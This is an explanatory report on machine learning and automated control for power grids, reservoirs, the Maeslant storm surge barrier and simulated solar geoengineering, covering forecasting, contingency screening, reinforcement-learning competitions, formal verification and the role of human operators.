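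### Balance and the N-1 rule

The wires of a grid store almost no electricity, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. A shortage slows the grid's spinning generators, which lowers its frequency from the normal 60 Hz in North America or 50 Hz in Europe. The frequency f initially changes at a rate of

df/dt = f₀ · (generation − demand) / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose a 60 Hz grid has 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy and loses a 1.5 GW power station. Its frequency starts to fall by 0.3 Hz per second. Protective equipment typically begins to disconnect customers after a drop of between 0.5 and 1 Hz, so the grid has two or three seconds to respond. Automatic controls do this work because no person could.

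The operator must also run the grid so that it would survive losing any one element, such as a line, transformer or generator. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, because a grid of N elements must still work with N − 1.

Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 60 MW each. If one fails, the other has to carry all 120 MW. It would overheat and sag, and protective equipment might disconnect it, which could overload other lines. The operator therefore has to limit the two lines to 50 MW each, or have a remedy ready that works before the remaining line overheats.

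In a larger grid, the flow from a lost line spreads over several others. A common approximation is

new flow on line m = old flow on m + d · (old flow on the lost line)

where d is the share of the lost flow that moves to line m. With two identical lines, d is 1. With three, it is one half, so three lines that carry 40 MW each would become two that carry 60 MW.

Checking a plan for a grid with 10,000 elements takes 10,000 calculations, one for the failure of each element. Checking every pair of failures would take nearly 50 million. Much of the interest in machine learning for grids comes from the number of calculations required.

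### Uses in order of authority

The table orders the main uses from least to most authority.

| Use | What the program learns | What an error can cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of demand, wind, sun and batteries | How present conditions relate to later supply and demand | Too little reserve, or money spent on reserve nobody needs | Deployed |
| Fast power-flow calculations | The flows and voltages that result from a pattern of supply, demand and connections | A study that misses an overload | Research |
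| Contingency screening | Which failures are likely to cause trouble | A dangerous failure that nobody studies in full | Research and trials |
| Recommended switching or load shedding | Which actions relieve an overload | A new overload or a needless outage, if the operator accepts bad advice | Prototypes |
| Automatic control | A rule that turns measurements into actions | Physical harm before anyone can step in | Research for transmission grids; in use in some buildings |

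CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* reports on a survey of 109 people from 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators. A working group of CIGRE, an association of power engineers, ran the survey and then chose five uses to study, based on their maturity and the industry's interest: renewable energy forecasting, the assessment of stability after a fault, alarm management, visual inspection of equipment, and congestion management. The survey ran from late 2022 to early 2023, so it is a poor guide to current adoption.

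### Forecasting

ERCOT has deployed two machine-learning forecasting tools. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, in total and for each battery. This matters because a battery that is nearly empty at sunset cannot replace solar power, whatever its rated output. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their use at short notice.

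Each tool updates its forecasts every hour, covering the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast is the average of predictions from seven kinds of model, most of them built from decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. As with the hybrid weather ensemble in the previous section, averaging helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, so it gives little protection in conditions missing from all their training records. ERCOT adds a neural network for some extreme weather.

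Operators cover forecast errors with reserve, generating capacity they keep ready but do not expect to use. A shortage costs far more than a surplus. Suppose holding a megawatt-hour of reserve costs $20 and running short by one costs customers $5,000. The operator should keep adding reserve until the chance of needing the last megawatt-hour falls to 20/5,000, or 0.4 per cent. To find that point, the operator must know the probability of rare, large errors, and a forecast can have an excellent average score while getting those probabilities wrong.

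ERCOT calculates its need for reserves and similar services once a year, and admits that this method could underestimate the need at times. Its list of potential uses for machine learning includes forecasting the need from current conditions and warning operators about weather that makes forecast errors more likely.

A model that works well can also become less accurate when conditions on the grid change. Between March and May 2020, pandemic restrictions reduced the weekday peak load in PJM's area by an average of 10.4 per cent. A model trained on earlier years had no examples of such conditions. Walter and colleagues add that most degradation is gradual, which makes it hard to decide when to retrain a model or switch to a backup. New data centres and rooftop solar panels cause this gradual degradation.

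The same account describes a forecasting project that PJM ended because nobody had the job of evaluating and maintaining the model. A volunteer team at PJM had built the model to forecast the power that the region exchanges with its neighbours. It performed very well for some of the connections, and the team had planned to put it into service.

PJM also dropped a program that detected unusual patterns in local demand. It could show disruption spreading as a storm crossed the region, but staff could not tell from its output how to respond.

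Every few minutes, ERCOT's dispatch software uses market data to decide how much each generator should produce and to calculate prices. Most of ERCOT's pricing anomalies come from errors in these data, and some could remain undetected for over six months under the current rule-based checks. In August 2025, ERCOT was developing a machine-learning tool to find such errors and trace their causes. The tool only raises alarms, and its early results were encouraging.

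### Learned power-flow calculations

A power-flow calculation works out the voltages and flows in a grid from the power that enters and leaves at each point. For every point i, the solution has to satisfy

Pᵢ = Vᵢ · Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

and a similar equation for reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains voltages without delivering energy. Here P is the net power entering the grid at that point, V is voltage, θᵢⱼ is the difference in timing between the alternating voltages at i and j, and G and B describe the lines. Conventional software guesses the voltages, measures how badly the equations fail, corrects the guess and repeats.

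To build a learned model that skips the repetition, developers solve the equations for many cases and train a network to go directly from the inputs to the answer. Many designs use a graph neural network, in which each point of the grid exchanges information with the points it is connected to. This lets the model use the pattern of connections, which changes whenever an operator opens a switch.

The equations also allow a more complete check of the answer than is available for learned climate projections. An engineer can put the predicted voltages into the right-hand side and see whether the result matches the known power at every point. This takes one pass of simple arithmetic, which is much less computation than solving the problem from the beginning. If the mismatch is large, conventional software can use the predicted voltages as its first guess and solve the equations from there.

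Some researchers want to train one large neural network for many grids and tasks. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory described such "grid foundation models" at a US Department of Energy meeting in July 2026. According to POWER Magazine, his teams train them on voltages, power and frequency under a wide range of conditions. Hamann said that operators analyse only a few of the possible scenarios, of which there can be billions, and that the new models can be up to a thousand times faster than existing methods. He also said that studies for connecting a data centre could take minutes instead of months or years.

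The speed is plausible, but to show that a model is accurate, developers would also need to report how often it misses an overload, particularly on grids and failures absent from its training data. A faster calculation would shorten only part of a connection study, because engineers also have to collect data, agree on assumptions and decide who pays for new equipment.

Intersolar's *Optimizing Grid Operation* describes GridFM, an open-source project to build foundation models for electricity networks. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves*, an article on planning new grid connections, that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning.

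The grid operator ERCOT's software for finding the cheapest safe dispatch is so slow that staff have to limit the number of cases they study in real time. ERCOT lists using machine learning to replace or speed up this software as a potential use, and calls its own assessment of the benefits preliminary.

### Screening contingencies

A contingency is a failure that the operator prepares for. An operator could use a learned program to pick out the contingencies that might be serious, then use conventional software to calculate the consequences of only those.

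Overall accuracy is a misleading measure for such a program. If 20 of 10,000 contingencies would cause an overload, a program that labels everything safe is right 99.8 per cent of the time but is useless. A better program might send 500 contingencies for full study and catch 19 of the 20. This would cut the work by 95 per cent but leave one dangerous failure unexamined. The developer can lower the threshold to catch more, but this requires more calculations.

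PJM faced the same imbalance in its outage tickets, which staff read to find the few that mention new equipment coming into service. It tested several machine-learning models for this task. The best one gave a reasonable balance between missed tickets and false alarms, but tickets from different companies needed different preparation, which complicated the process and risked treating some companies differently. Walter and colleagues report that PJM kept the job with its staff.

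A learned program for screening grid security can be useful even if operators do not fully trust it. They can keep the conventional check of all single failures and use the program to search combinations of failures they would otherwise ignore. If the program misses a case, they are no worse off than before, as long as they do not treat its search as complete.

### Recommending what to do

When a line is at risk of overload, grid operators usually redispatch, which means they pay some generators to produce less and others to produce more. Changing how the grid is connected can be cheaper because it uses switches the grid company already owns.

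Suppose 150 MW has to travel from a power station at A to a city at C. One line runs directly from A to C, and two others form a route through B. If all three lines have the same electrical properties, the direct line carries 100 MW and the route through B carries 50 MW. If the direct line is rated at 90 MW, it is overloaded. Disconnecting it sends all 150 MW through B, which is safe if both lines on that route are rated at 160 MW.

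But after the switch, the loss of either remaining line would black out the city. A program that checked only present flows would still recommend the switch, so the program also has to test each new arrangement against the N-1 rule.

Siemens Energy is leading a project with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and a utility in Orlando to build a system that recommends switching actions to grid operators. The project is one of 278 that the Department of Energy announced on 22 July 2026. The system will generate safe options and rank them by risk, technical limits and the operators' preferences. Operators will review every recommendation before anyone acts on it. In the first phase, the team will produce an open-source prototype and compare it with conventional power-flow methods. According to POWER Magazine, nearly all the awards are for such first phases, which test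 whether an idea merits more work.

PJM has studied recommendations for a more drastic measure, disconnecting some customers in advance. It told a utility to do this during a violent windstorm in 2022, because a further failure could have started a cascade of outages. PJM's tools and procedures suit the typical case of one failure and one overloaded element, but during the storm PJM had to deal with 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies and several limits at once.

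PJM researchers later developed a method for such cases. An optimisation program calculates how much demand to cut to stay within all the limits, and a machine-learning clustering program, which groups similar items, generates alternative sets of local circuits that would achieve the cut. The tests succeeded, but Walter and colleagues write that an operator would still have to verify the plan before PJM sent it to a utility.

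That check is useful only if the operator has time to make it and can detect a bad plan. An operator can quickly confirm that a proposed cut removes the overloads, but it takes much longer to establish that no smaller cut would have been enough.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

In 2019, RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The competitions gave researchers a common simulator for testing reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. RTE's researchers and their partners, including the US Electric Power Research Institute, wanted software that could help operators manage a grid full of renewable power. Jeremy Renshaw, the institute's head of AI, told E&E News in *Wanted* that operators were "already stretched to the limit".

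The simulated grid advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the program receives the grid's state, including the flow on every line, the output of each generator, the demand at each point and the position of the switches. It can then disconnect or reconnect a line, move connections within a substation, change the output of generators, or do nothing. A line disconnects if it stays overloaded for too long. The simulation ends early if the grid can no longer supply its customers.

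A typical reward has the form

r = −(cost of energy lost in the wires + cost of redispatch + cost of any blackout)

so the program earns most by keeping the grid running cheaply. The large penalty may arrive hours after the action that made it unavoidable, which is the main reason to use reinforcement learning here instead of choosing the best action for the next five minutes.

The number of possible actions makes learning difficult. Many substations have two busbars (heavy conductors), and each line, generator or load can connect to either one. A substation with k connections has 2ᵏ⁻¹ distinct arrangements. One with ten connections has 512, and five such substations together have about 35 trillion. Designers of successful programs usually narrow these to a few hundred or a few thousand promising actions before training.

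Many of the strongest entries also gave the learned part a narrow role. They did nothing while all line flows were well below their limits. When a line approached its limit, a neural network proposed several actions, and the program tested them in the simulator before choosing one. Such programs kept the grid running through many periods when doing nothing would have caused a blackout, partly because the simulator tests screened out the neural network's bad proposals. Researchers have since reported agents that outperform humans at this kind of switching in simulation.

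The Siemens Energy project continues this line of work under more realistic conditions, with a utility as a partner. The competitions scored programs on their own actions, but success in this project depends on producing recommendations that operators will accept.

### Differences between the simulator and the grid

An agent in a competition receives complete and accurate measurements, but on a real grid some sensors fail, readings arrive late, and the operator's record of which switches are open may be wrong. The agent's actions can also fail, because a switch that always works in simulation may jam after years outdoors.

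The reward also leaves out some risks and side effects. In a simple version of the game, a program can leave the grid one failure away from a blackout and lose no points if that failure does not occur. In some later competitions, RTE's team added an opponent that disconnects lines, which encourages caution, though a program can still learn that opponent's patterns. Frequent switching also wears out equipment and makes the grid harder for staff to follow. A program learns to avoid these effects only if the reward penalises them.

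Another difference is the time scale. A five-minute power-flow simulation shows where the grid settles after a change, but not the oscillations in the seconds before it settles. Some actions that look safe at five-minute intervals could make generators lose synchrony. Engineers need more detailed simulations, which take longer to run, to study these rapid events. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has one of the 2026 awards for using machine learning in these simulations.

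PNNL has also worked on closed-loop emergency control in a project called HADREC, which uses deep reinforcement learning to respond in real time. Learned control would have its strongest advantage in emergencies, because a person cannot act within a second or two. Errors would also be hardest to stop then, so such a controller would need an independent override mechanism, which a later section covers.

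### Why operators have moved slowly

ERCOT's data is spread across separate systems, and much of it is incomplete or inconsistent. Few of its staff are trained in machine learning, because it has mainly hired people with experience in power systems. Security standards for critical infrastructure restrict its use of cloud computing, which companies in other industries use to train large models. ERCOT also says adoption has been slow partly because a learned model's output is hard to explain.

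Operators can reduce some of these obstacles with money and training. PJM opened an online academy for data skills in 2023, and more than 333 employees had spent nearly 4,000 hours on it by the time of the 2024 paper. PJM has also tried a chatbot that searches its manuals, a low-risk example of the language-model assistants discussed later.

The need for explanation is harder to meet. Several techniques estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, and ERCOT expects them to increase trust. But a wrong prediction can still have a clear explanation. A conventional power-flow calculation of the effect of a recommended switching action is better evidence than an explanation of why the model recommended it.

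The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops reliability standards for the continent's main grids, has written a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper links the subject to rapid growth in research and commercial products, and to the increasing complexity of the grid. The white paper is not binding, unlike the standards covered later.

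The PNNL review *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* calls for control-room interfaces that let people validate results and stay actively engaged. Like PJM's decision on load shedding, this approach would keep the final check with a person, at least for decisions that allow enough time for it.

### Automatic control of demand in a cold week

Learned systems already have more authority on the customers' side of the electricity meter, where some adjust the heating and cooling of commercial buildings without a person approving each change. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research institute, estimated what these systems could do for the grid as a whole (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024, *The use of AI for improving energy security*).

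The team used PyPSA, an open-source model of power systems, to simulate the European grid with and without three widely deployed applications. The simulation covered a very cold week in which the grid had difficulty meeting household demand for heating. The results below come from a summary by RAND.

| Application | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load reduction | Runs heating and cooling in large buildings more efficiently | Reserves more than doubled; average costs fell by about 10% |
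| Load shifting | Moves consumption to cheaper hours | Better reserves and smaller swings in demand; little effect on prices |
| Wind-farm control | Adjusts the turbines automatically | Almost no savings |

A modest saving can produce this doubling of reserves when supplies are tight. If a grid has 100 GW of capacity and 95 GW of demand, its reserve is 5 GW. Cutting demand by 5 GW, or about 5 per cent, doubles the reserve to 10 GW. On a mild day with 60 GW of demand, the same cut would raise the reserve by only an eighth, from 40 GW to 45 GW.

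The team modelled each application as a set of assumed effects. The study therefore estimates how much the grid would gain if the applications worked as assumed, but does not test whether they would. For example, a building controller that performs well in an ordinary winter may do worse in the coldest week, when the grid needs it most.

Van Soest and colleagues found no evidence that applications on the grid's side of the meter were effective, though they caution that this may reflect the limits of their method. They also found that combining applications did not improve every aspect of energy security. Load shifting might cause problems even when each controller works correctly. If a million homes each delay 1 kW of consumption until the cheapest hour, demand in that hour rises by 1 GW, creating a new peak.

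### When more operators adopt AI

A second RAND team studied the effects of wider adoption directly. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing game about an electricity grid. Some players run generators and choose how much to produce. Others are load aggregators, which buy power on behalf of groups of customers and choose how much to consume. The game's measure of overall welfare is

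W = benefits of consumption − costs of generation − λ · |generation − demand − losses|

where λ is a large number, so that any imbalance is expensive for everyone.

At each step, the program picks one player at random to make a new choice, unless a communication fault has cut that player off. The player chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(T · u(a)), where u(a) is the player's payoff from that action and T determines how strongly the player favours the best action. Good actions are much more likely than bad ones, but the player sometimes chooses a bad one.

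Tapia and colleagues separately tested four advantages that AI might give a player: a wider choice of actions, more frequent turns, fewer communication faults, and a stronger preference for the best action. In the test of wider choice, a player with AI could choose any feasible level of output or demand, while a player without it could move only slightly from its current level. The team gave AI to between one and twelve players of each kind, and also to six players of only one kind, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

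Only the wider choice of actions caused problems. With one adopter of each kind, welfare rose steadily but slowly towards its highest level, near zero on the model's scale. With a few more adopters, it rose faster and remained fairly stable. With many adopters, it rose faster still, but more and more runs then fell towards a much worse state, with welfare at about −4.5 million. The same happened when the team repeated the original game, in which every player has the full choice of actions, and no run of that version recovered after settling in the worse state.

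The likely mechanism is that players who can make larger changes can also make mistakes that are harder for others to correct. A player limited to 5 MW changes can make a mistake of at most 5 MW, which the next player can correct, but a player who can cut output from 50 MW to zero can leave a gap that ten of the limited players would need to fill. If several players can make such large cuts, another large mistake may come before the others have corrected the first.

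When the team restricted the AI players to small changes too, but left their other advantages in place, the runs stopped collapsing and settled at about −970,000. This was much better than the bad state but worse than the average of roughly −15,000 with one adopter of each kind, so the restriction made the system safer but reduced the benefit. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a wider limit might do better.

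This is weak evidence about real grids. The simulation contains no machine learning, only players with longer or shorter lists of options, and the dangerous mistakes come from the random choice that the researchers built in. A real controller might make fewer errors, or have limits on how quickly it can change output. The game also does not model frequency or individual power lines that could overload, so it cannot show a cascading failure. The team could not fully reproduce the original game's results, and its working paper has not been peer reviewed.

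RAND's summary states the finding more strongly. It describes simulations of "a working power grid" in which operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves. But in the game, players without AI just have fewer actions available, and no player tries to understand the others.

The experiment shows how a test of one system can miss a problem that appears when there are many. Each AI player followed the same rule whether there was one adopter or twelve, and the trial with one of each kind went well, so a company that tested its product alone would have found nothing wrong.

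There is reason to expect such problems outside this game too, because companies that use the same model can make the same errors. Suppose 25 companies each forecast their own demand with a typical error of 20 MW. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error is typically 20 × √25, or 100 MW. If all 25 buy the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, the total is 500 MW. The grid then needs five times as much reserve to cover the error, even though each company's forecast is as accurate as before.

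RAND recommends that regulators set up sandboxes where companies can test their systems before connecting them to the grid. A sandbox could detect a shared error or a chain of large reactions only if it ran many systems together, including multiple copies of the most popular product, and increased the number of systems in steps.

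## Reservoirs, flood barriers and simulated solar geoengineering

A fault on a power grid can spread within seconds, but a reservoir usually takes days to fill, and forecasters can often predict a storm surge a day or more ahead. A program that controls a dam or flood barrier therefore has time to use a forecast, and people have time to check its decisions. Researchers have also used control programs in climate models to simulate solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. These programs typically make one decision a year.

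### Keeping water and keeping room for a flood

Many large reservoirs store water for dry months and also protect the valley below from floods. These purposes conflict, because a full reservoir has no room for a flood and an empty one has no water for the summer. The stored volume S changes each day according to

S(t + 1) = S(t) + inflow − release − losses

The operator controls only the release, and a very large release would itself flood the valley.

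The traditional solution is a rule curve, which gives the highest level at which the operator may hold the water on each date. Where winters are wet, the curve stays low from autumn until early spring and then rises. If a storm pushes the water above the curve, the operator has to release the excess as soon as the river downstream can carry it. Engineers base the curve on past floods, so it doesn't change with the current forecast. An operator may have to release water in February even when no more rain is forecast, and then run short in August.

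Forecast-informed reservoir operation lets the operator depart from the curve when the forecast allows it. The amount of extra water that is safe to keep depends on how quickly the operator could get rid of it:

extra storage ≤ safe release rate × reliable warning time

Suppose the river below the dam can carry an extra 100 cubic metres a second without flooding. With three days' warning of a storm, the operator could release about 26 million cubic metres before it arrived, so it would be safe to keep that much water above the curve. If forecasts of heavy rain are reliable only one day ahead, that amount falls to about 9 million.

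An ensemble forecast can help the operator decide when to start releasing water. Software calculates the water level under each forecast in the ensemble and counts how many end above the safe level. If 5 out of 50 do, and the agreed tolerance is 2 per cent, the operator releases enough water that no more than one does. The tolerance can be higher for a storm ten days away, because there will be time to act later. At Lake Mendocino in California, the best-known trial site, the US Army Corps of Engineers has allowed operators to keep extra winter water when forecasts show no large storm.

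This method makes the dam's safety depend on forecasts of rare, heavy rain over one river basin. If a forecast predicted too little rain, as ECMWF's ensembles did for Storm Hans, an operator who relied on it would release too little water before the storm and have less room to store the floodwater than the old curve would have provided.

### What reinforcement learning adds

A rule curve uses only the date and the water level. A program trained by reinforcement learning can also use the forecast, the demand for water and the state of other reservoirs. It can learn from thousands of simulated years how today's release affects next summer's supply.

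*Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of simulated problems for testing control programs, includes a dam. Each day, the program sets how much water to release, and the simulator updates the water level. The aim is to meet daily demand without letting the reservoir overflow. The tested program was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that changes the program's policy in small steps. It avoided overflows much better than four simple rules, which released a random amount, a fixed middle amount, the maximum amount, or an amount based on recent demand.

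None of those four rules depends on the water level. The result therefore shows that the program learned something useful, but not that it would do better than a rule curve or an experienced operator. The dam's historical data reflect the decisions of human experts, so researchers could compare the program with those experts or train a program to imitate them.

*MARLIN* (2025) describes a controller for a network of reservoirs, each managed using only local information. The controller has four goals (safety, supply, ecology and efficiency) and must keep releases and water levels within limits. The paper argues that forecasting the whole network from one place is unreliable because errors grow as they pass from one reservoir to the next. The design also includes guidance from a language model, because some important information arrives as text or as a sudden jump in demand after a human decision.

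No policy can do best on all four goals, so somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose a program gets a penalty of 1 for each cubic metre of water shortage and 50 for each cubic metre of overflow. It will take a 1 per cent chance of spilling a million cubic metres if this saves more than 500,000 cubic metres for the summer. If the overflow penalty is 500, it has to save more than 5 million. The choice of penalties therefore determines how much flood risk the town downstream bears for the sake of the people who use the water.

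The discount on later rewards matters more for a reservoir than for a faster system. With daily steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a shortage 180 days away counts for only 16 per cent as much as one today, so the program gains little by saving spring water for the autumn. With a factor of 0.999, the same shortage counts for 84 per cent.

Historical records also contain few large floods. A 30-year record has about 11,000 daily entries, but there is a 74 per cent chance that it contains no flood of the size expected once in 100 years. Developers can add simulated floods to the training data if the simulated rain is realistic.

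Research on learned reservoir control still takes place almost entirely in simulation, and neither *Gym4ReaL* nor *MARLIN* put a learned program in charge of a real gate. Because release decisions are often daily, a dam owner could first have the program recommend releases and compare its advice with the operators' choices over several wet seasons. Before connecting it to the gates, engineers would also need a limit on the water level that the program could not override (see the next section).

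### The Maeslant barrier

A computer decides when to close the Maeslant barrier, the largest automated storm surge barrier in the Netherlands, which protects Rotterdam and its port from the North Sea. Engineers wrote the rules its software follows, and no part of the software learned from data. The barrier is a useful precedent because it shows how much checking engineers did before they gave a program this much authority.

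The barrier has two hollow walls, each 22 m high and 210 m long, which normally rest in docks on either side of the shipping canal. To close it, the control system floods the docks so that the walls float, and machines called locomobiles push them into the canal. The walls then fill with water and sink to the bottom. To open the barrier, pumps empty the walls until they float, and the locomobiles pull them back.

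*A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes three programs that operate the barrier. BOS, the decision and support system, decides when to close and open it. BesW operates the pumps, valves and dock doors, and BesL moves the locomobiles.

BOS uses weather and water measurements to simulate the coming tide. According to CGI, which now owns the original developer, the system recalculates the expected water levels every ten minutes. It closes the barrier if it forecasts a level above 3.00 m at Rotterdam or 2.90 m at Dordrecht, further inland, both measured from the Dutch reference level. An unnecessary closure stops ships from reaching a major port and holds back the Rhine, which can then flood the land behind the barrier.

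### Why the designers chose a computer

The barrier had to be as reliable as a dike. Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans (1999), in *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods*, report that the designers put the human failure rate at about one in 1,000 for tasks as complex as deciding on a closure and carrying it out. The designers considered this too high, so they required BOS to fail less than once in 10,000 times when closing the barrier and less than once in 100,000 when opening it. Failure to open is more dangerous because river water could build up behind the closed walls and destroy them. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, give one in 100,000 as the limit for both failures.

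The one-in-1,000 figure is a general estimate of human error and does not come from observing barrier crews. A trained team with several hours to check its decision might do better, but its members could all trust the same wrong forecast.

The software is also only one part of a barrier that can fail. A Dutch flood-safety adviser told EenVandaag, in *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen*, that the standard for the whole barrier allows one failure in 100 closures. A program that fails once in 10,000 times accounts for 1 per cent of that allowance, while human operators who fail once in 1,000 times would account for 10 per cent. Using the program leaves more of the allowance for pumps, power supplies and other equipment, but the barrier still cannot be more reliable than that equipment.

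### How engineers checked the software

The developers of BOS followed the draft of an international standard, now called IEC 61508, which grades safety systems on four levels. For the highest level, which includes BOS, the standard strongly recommends reviews, an independent test team and formal methods. Formal methods describe a program in mathematical language precise enough for a tool to check.

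The team used two such languages. It specified the program's functions in Z, which is based on set theory and logic, and used Promela to describe how the program's parts exchange messages. A tool called Spin then searched the Promela descriptions for deadlocks, in which two parts wait for each other forever. The project took three years and about 25 person-years of work, and produced 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of program code.

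Chaudron and colleagues say the team found more errors while writing the formal descriptions than while checking them afterwards. Writing in mathematical language forced the engineers to decide what should happen in cases that the original text had left open, such as recovery from an error. The independent testers could also start writing tests from the specification before the programmers had finished the code.

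However, the team did not prove any of the code correct, and only small parts of the design received full mathematical analysis. The evidence for the method's benefits is also weak, because it comes from interviews with people who worked on the project, and nobody built a second version without formal methods for comparison. Other researchers later compared the code for one component, which determines whether the water level is too high, with its formal specification and found some discrepancies.

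Goorden and colleagues point out a larger gap, which is that the rules for when and how to operate the barrier were written in ordinary language and never formalised. They have since turned some of these rules into 95 precise requirements, from which software can construct a controller that obeys them. One rule seemed to mean that the docks could start to fill only after the harbour control centre had confirmed a message. Experts on the barrier explained that BOS should wait a limited time for the confirmation, then issue a warning and carry on. If a controller had followed the first interpretation, a lost message could have left Rotterdam unprotected.

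Beers and colleagues recently checked BesW, the program that operates the pumps, valves and doors, much more fully. Their model of it has about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible states. Checking these one by one at a million a second would take about 16 years, so the tools process large groups of states together. The team checked 40 properties, such as the rule that the process of opening a dock door finishes only when at least two switches show that the door is open. Thirty-six held immediately, most of the others held after the team refined the model or the wording of the property, and one was fundamentally wrong. The team also found a design fault that could turn on more pumps than the power supply allows when some pumps break down.

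This check covered the written design, with simplified water levels and only some combinations of failed pumps and valves. The physical barrier still needs testing, so Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, closes it once a year before the storm season. WOS, in *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil*, reported that one such test would stop shipping for more than 15 hours, so frequent tests would be expensive. Thirty closures in a row without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in ten, so experience alone cannot confirm a limit of one in 10,000.

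### The closure of 21 December 2023

The barrier first closed in a storm in November 2007. It did so again in January 2018, when all five major Dutch barriers were closed simultaneously for the first time, according to the NL Times article *All large Dutch storm gates closed after storm sweeps the country*. Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman write in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw* that every closure before December 2023 either was a test or resulted from action by the operator.

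Storm Pia brought the first automatic closure at the normal threshold. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, the official account of the storm, give the following times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:00, 21 December | BOS pages the operational team and expects to close the barrier at 20:10 |
| 03:00 | The team is in place |
| 12:10 | The port receives an advance warning |
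| 16:30 | The port receives a request to stop shipping within two hours |
| 20:10 | The walls move into the canal |
| 21:30 | Both walls are on the bottom |
| 02:00, 22 December | The river level rises above the sea level |
| 04:00 | The walls are afloat again |
| 05:00 | Shipping resumes |

BOS controlled the whole closure. The team's job was to watch and to intervene if BOS failed or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but it did not have to intervene. The schedule was favourable, as team members had 17 hours between joining the team and the closure. A later section considers when people can do such a job well.

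The water at Rotterdam peaked at 2.44 m. The national warning service had forecast 3.00 m if the barrier stayed open, which was exactly the threshold. Its forecasts for the main coastal stations that night ranged from 3 cm too low to 58 cm too high. An error of a few centimetres could therefore have changed the decision. Verification can show that BOS follows its rules, but forecasters still have to supply it with accurate water levels.

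The barrier also shows that verified software needs continual upkeep. Goorden and colleagues report that few people in industry still understand Z and Promela, so a company hired to update BOS might not be able to reuse the original specifications. EenVandaag reports that the barrier's software is due for replacement and that two of the six Dutch storm surge barriers failed to meet their legal requirements in 2025.

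A learned controller would be harder to check than BOS, the program that controls the Maeslant barrier. With BOS, engineers could state the rule that the walls must not move until the dock doors are open, then search the design for any sequence of events that breaks it. They could set the same rule for a learned program, but its decisions depend on many numbers set in training, and no written design explains them. The barrier is therefore evidence for giving high authority to a program with a narrow task and explicit rules, but much weaker evidence for giving it to a neural network.

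### Feedback control of simulated aerosols

Stratospheric aerosol injection is the most studied form of solar geoengineering. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny reflective droplets, as it does after a large volcanic eruption. The control programs described here exist only in simulations.

The amount of cooling from a given injection is uncertain, so researchers let a feedback algorithm adjust the injections. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) describes how this works in a climate model that includes the aerosols. The algorithm reads the simulated temperature at each latitude ψ and summarises it with three patterns:

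- L₀ = 1, which gives the global average
- L₁ = sin ψ, which compares the northern hemisphere with the southern
- L₂ = (3 sin² ψ − 1)/2, which compares the poles with the tropics

Injections at different latitudes can produce aerosol layers whose patterns roughly match those latitudes. Studies often use four sites, at 15° and 30° north and south of the equator. If the north becomes too warm relative to the south, the algorithm moves some of the injection north. An algorithm that controlled only the global average could let one hemisphere cool too much, which would shift the tropical rain belt.

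For each target, a typical algorithm calculates

u(t) = u₀(t) + K₁ · e(t) + K₂ · Σ e

where u is the injection for the coming year, u₀ is an advance estimate of what is needed, e is the difference between the temperature and its target, and Σ e is the sum of all such differences so far. K₁ and K₂ are fixed numbers.

The algorithm includes the sum because reacting only to the current error would leave some of the warming in place. Suppose the planet would be 0.5 °C too warm without injections, and that each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year cools it by 0.1 °C. If the algorithm injects 5 million tonnes a year for each degree of current error, the temperature settles 0.33 °C above the target. With the sum included, the injection keeps increasing until the error is zero, at 5 million tonnes a year. If each million tonnes turns out to cool the planet by only 0.08 °C, the algorithm settles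 at 6.25 million tonnes a year without anyone correcting the estimate.

Feedback can therefore reach a temperature target without an accurate model, but it responds slowly because the oceans take years to react and a single warm year may be due to chance. It also corrects only the variables it measures, so an algorithm that meets all three temperature targets could still leave some regions with too little rain.

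### Learning to control the climate in an emulator

Reinforcement learning could in principle handle more goals and more injection sites. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019), a broad survey, suggests using it to decide where and when to release aerosols. It rates the field's impact as uncertain and quotes the geoengineering researchers MacMartin and Kravitz, who call any practical deployment "one of the most critical engineering design and control challenges ever considered".

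Training the program directly in a climate model would take too long. The physical model CM4 runs at 16 simulated years a day. At that speed, one 50-year trial takes about three days, and 10,000 trials in a row would take more than 80 years. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019) therefore proposes training the program in a fast emulator of the model.

Such an emulator would have to work in conditions that are rare in existing data. Under aerosol injection, carbon dioxide stays high while the aerosols hold the temperature down, and the emulator ACE2-SOM could not separate the effects of carbon dioxide from those of temperature.

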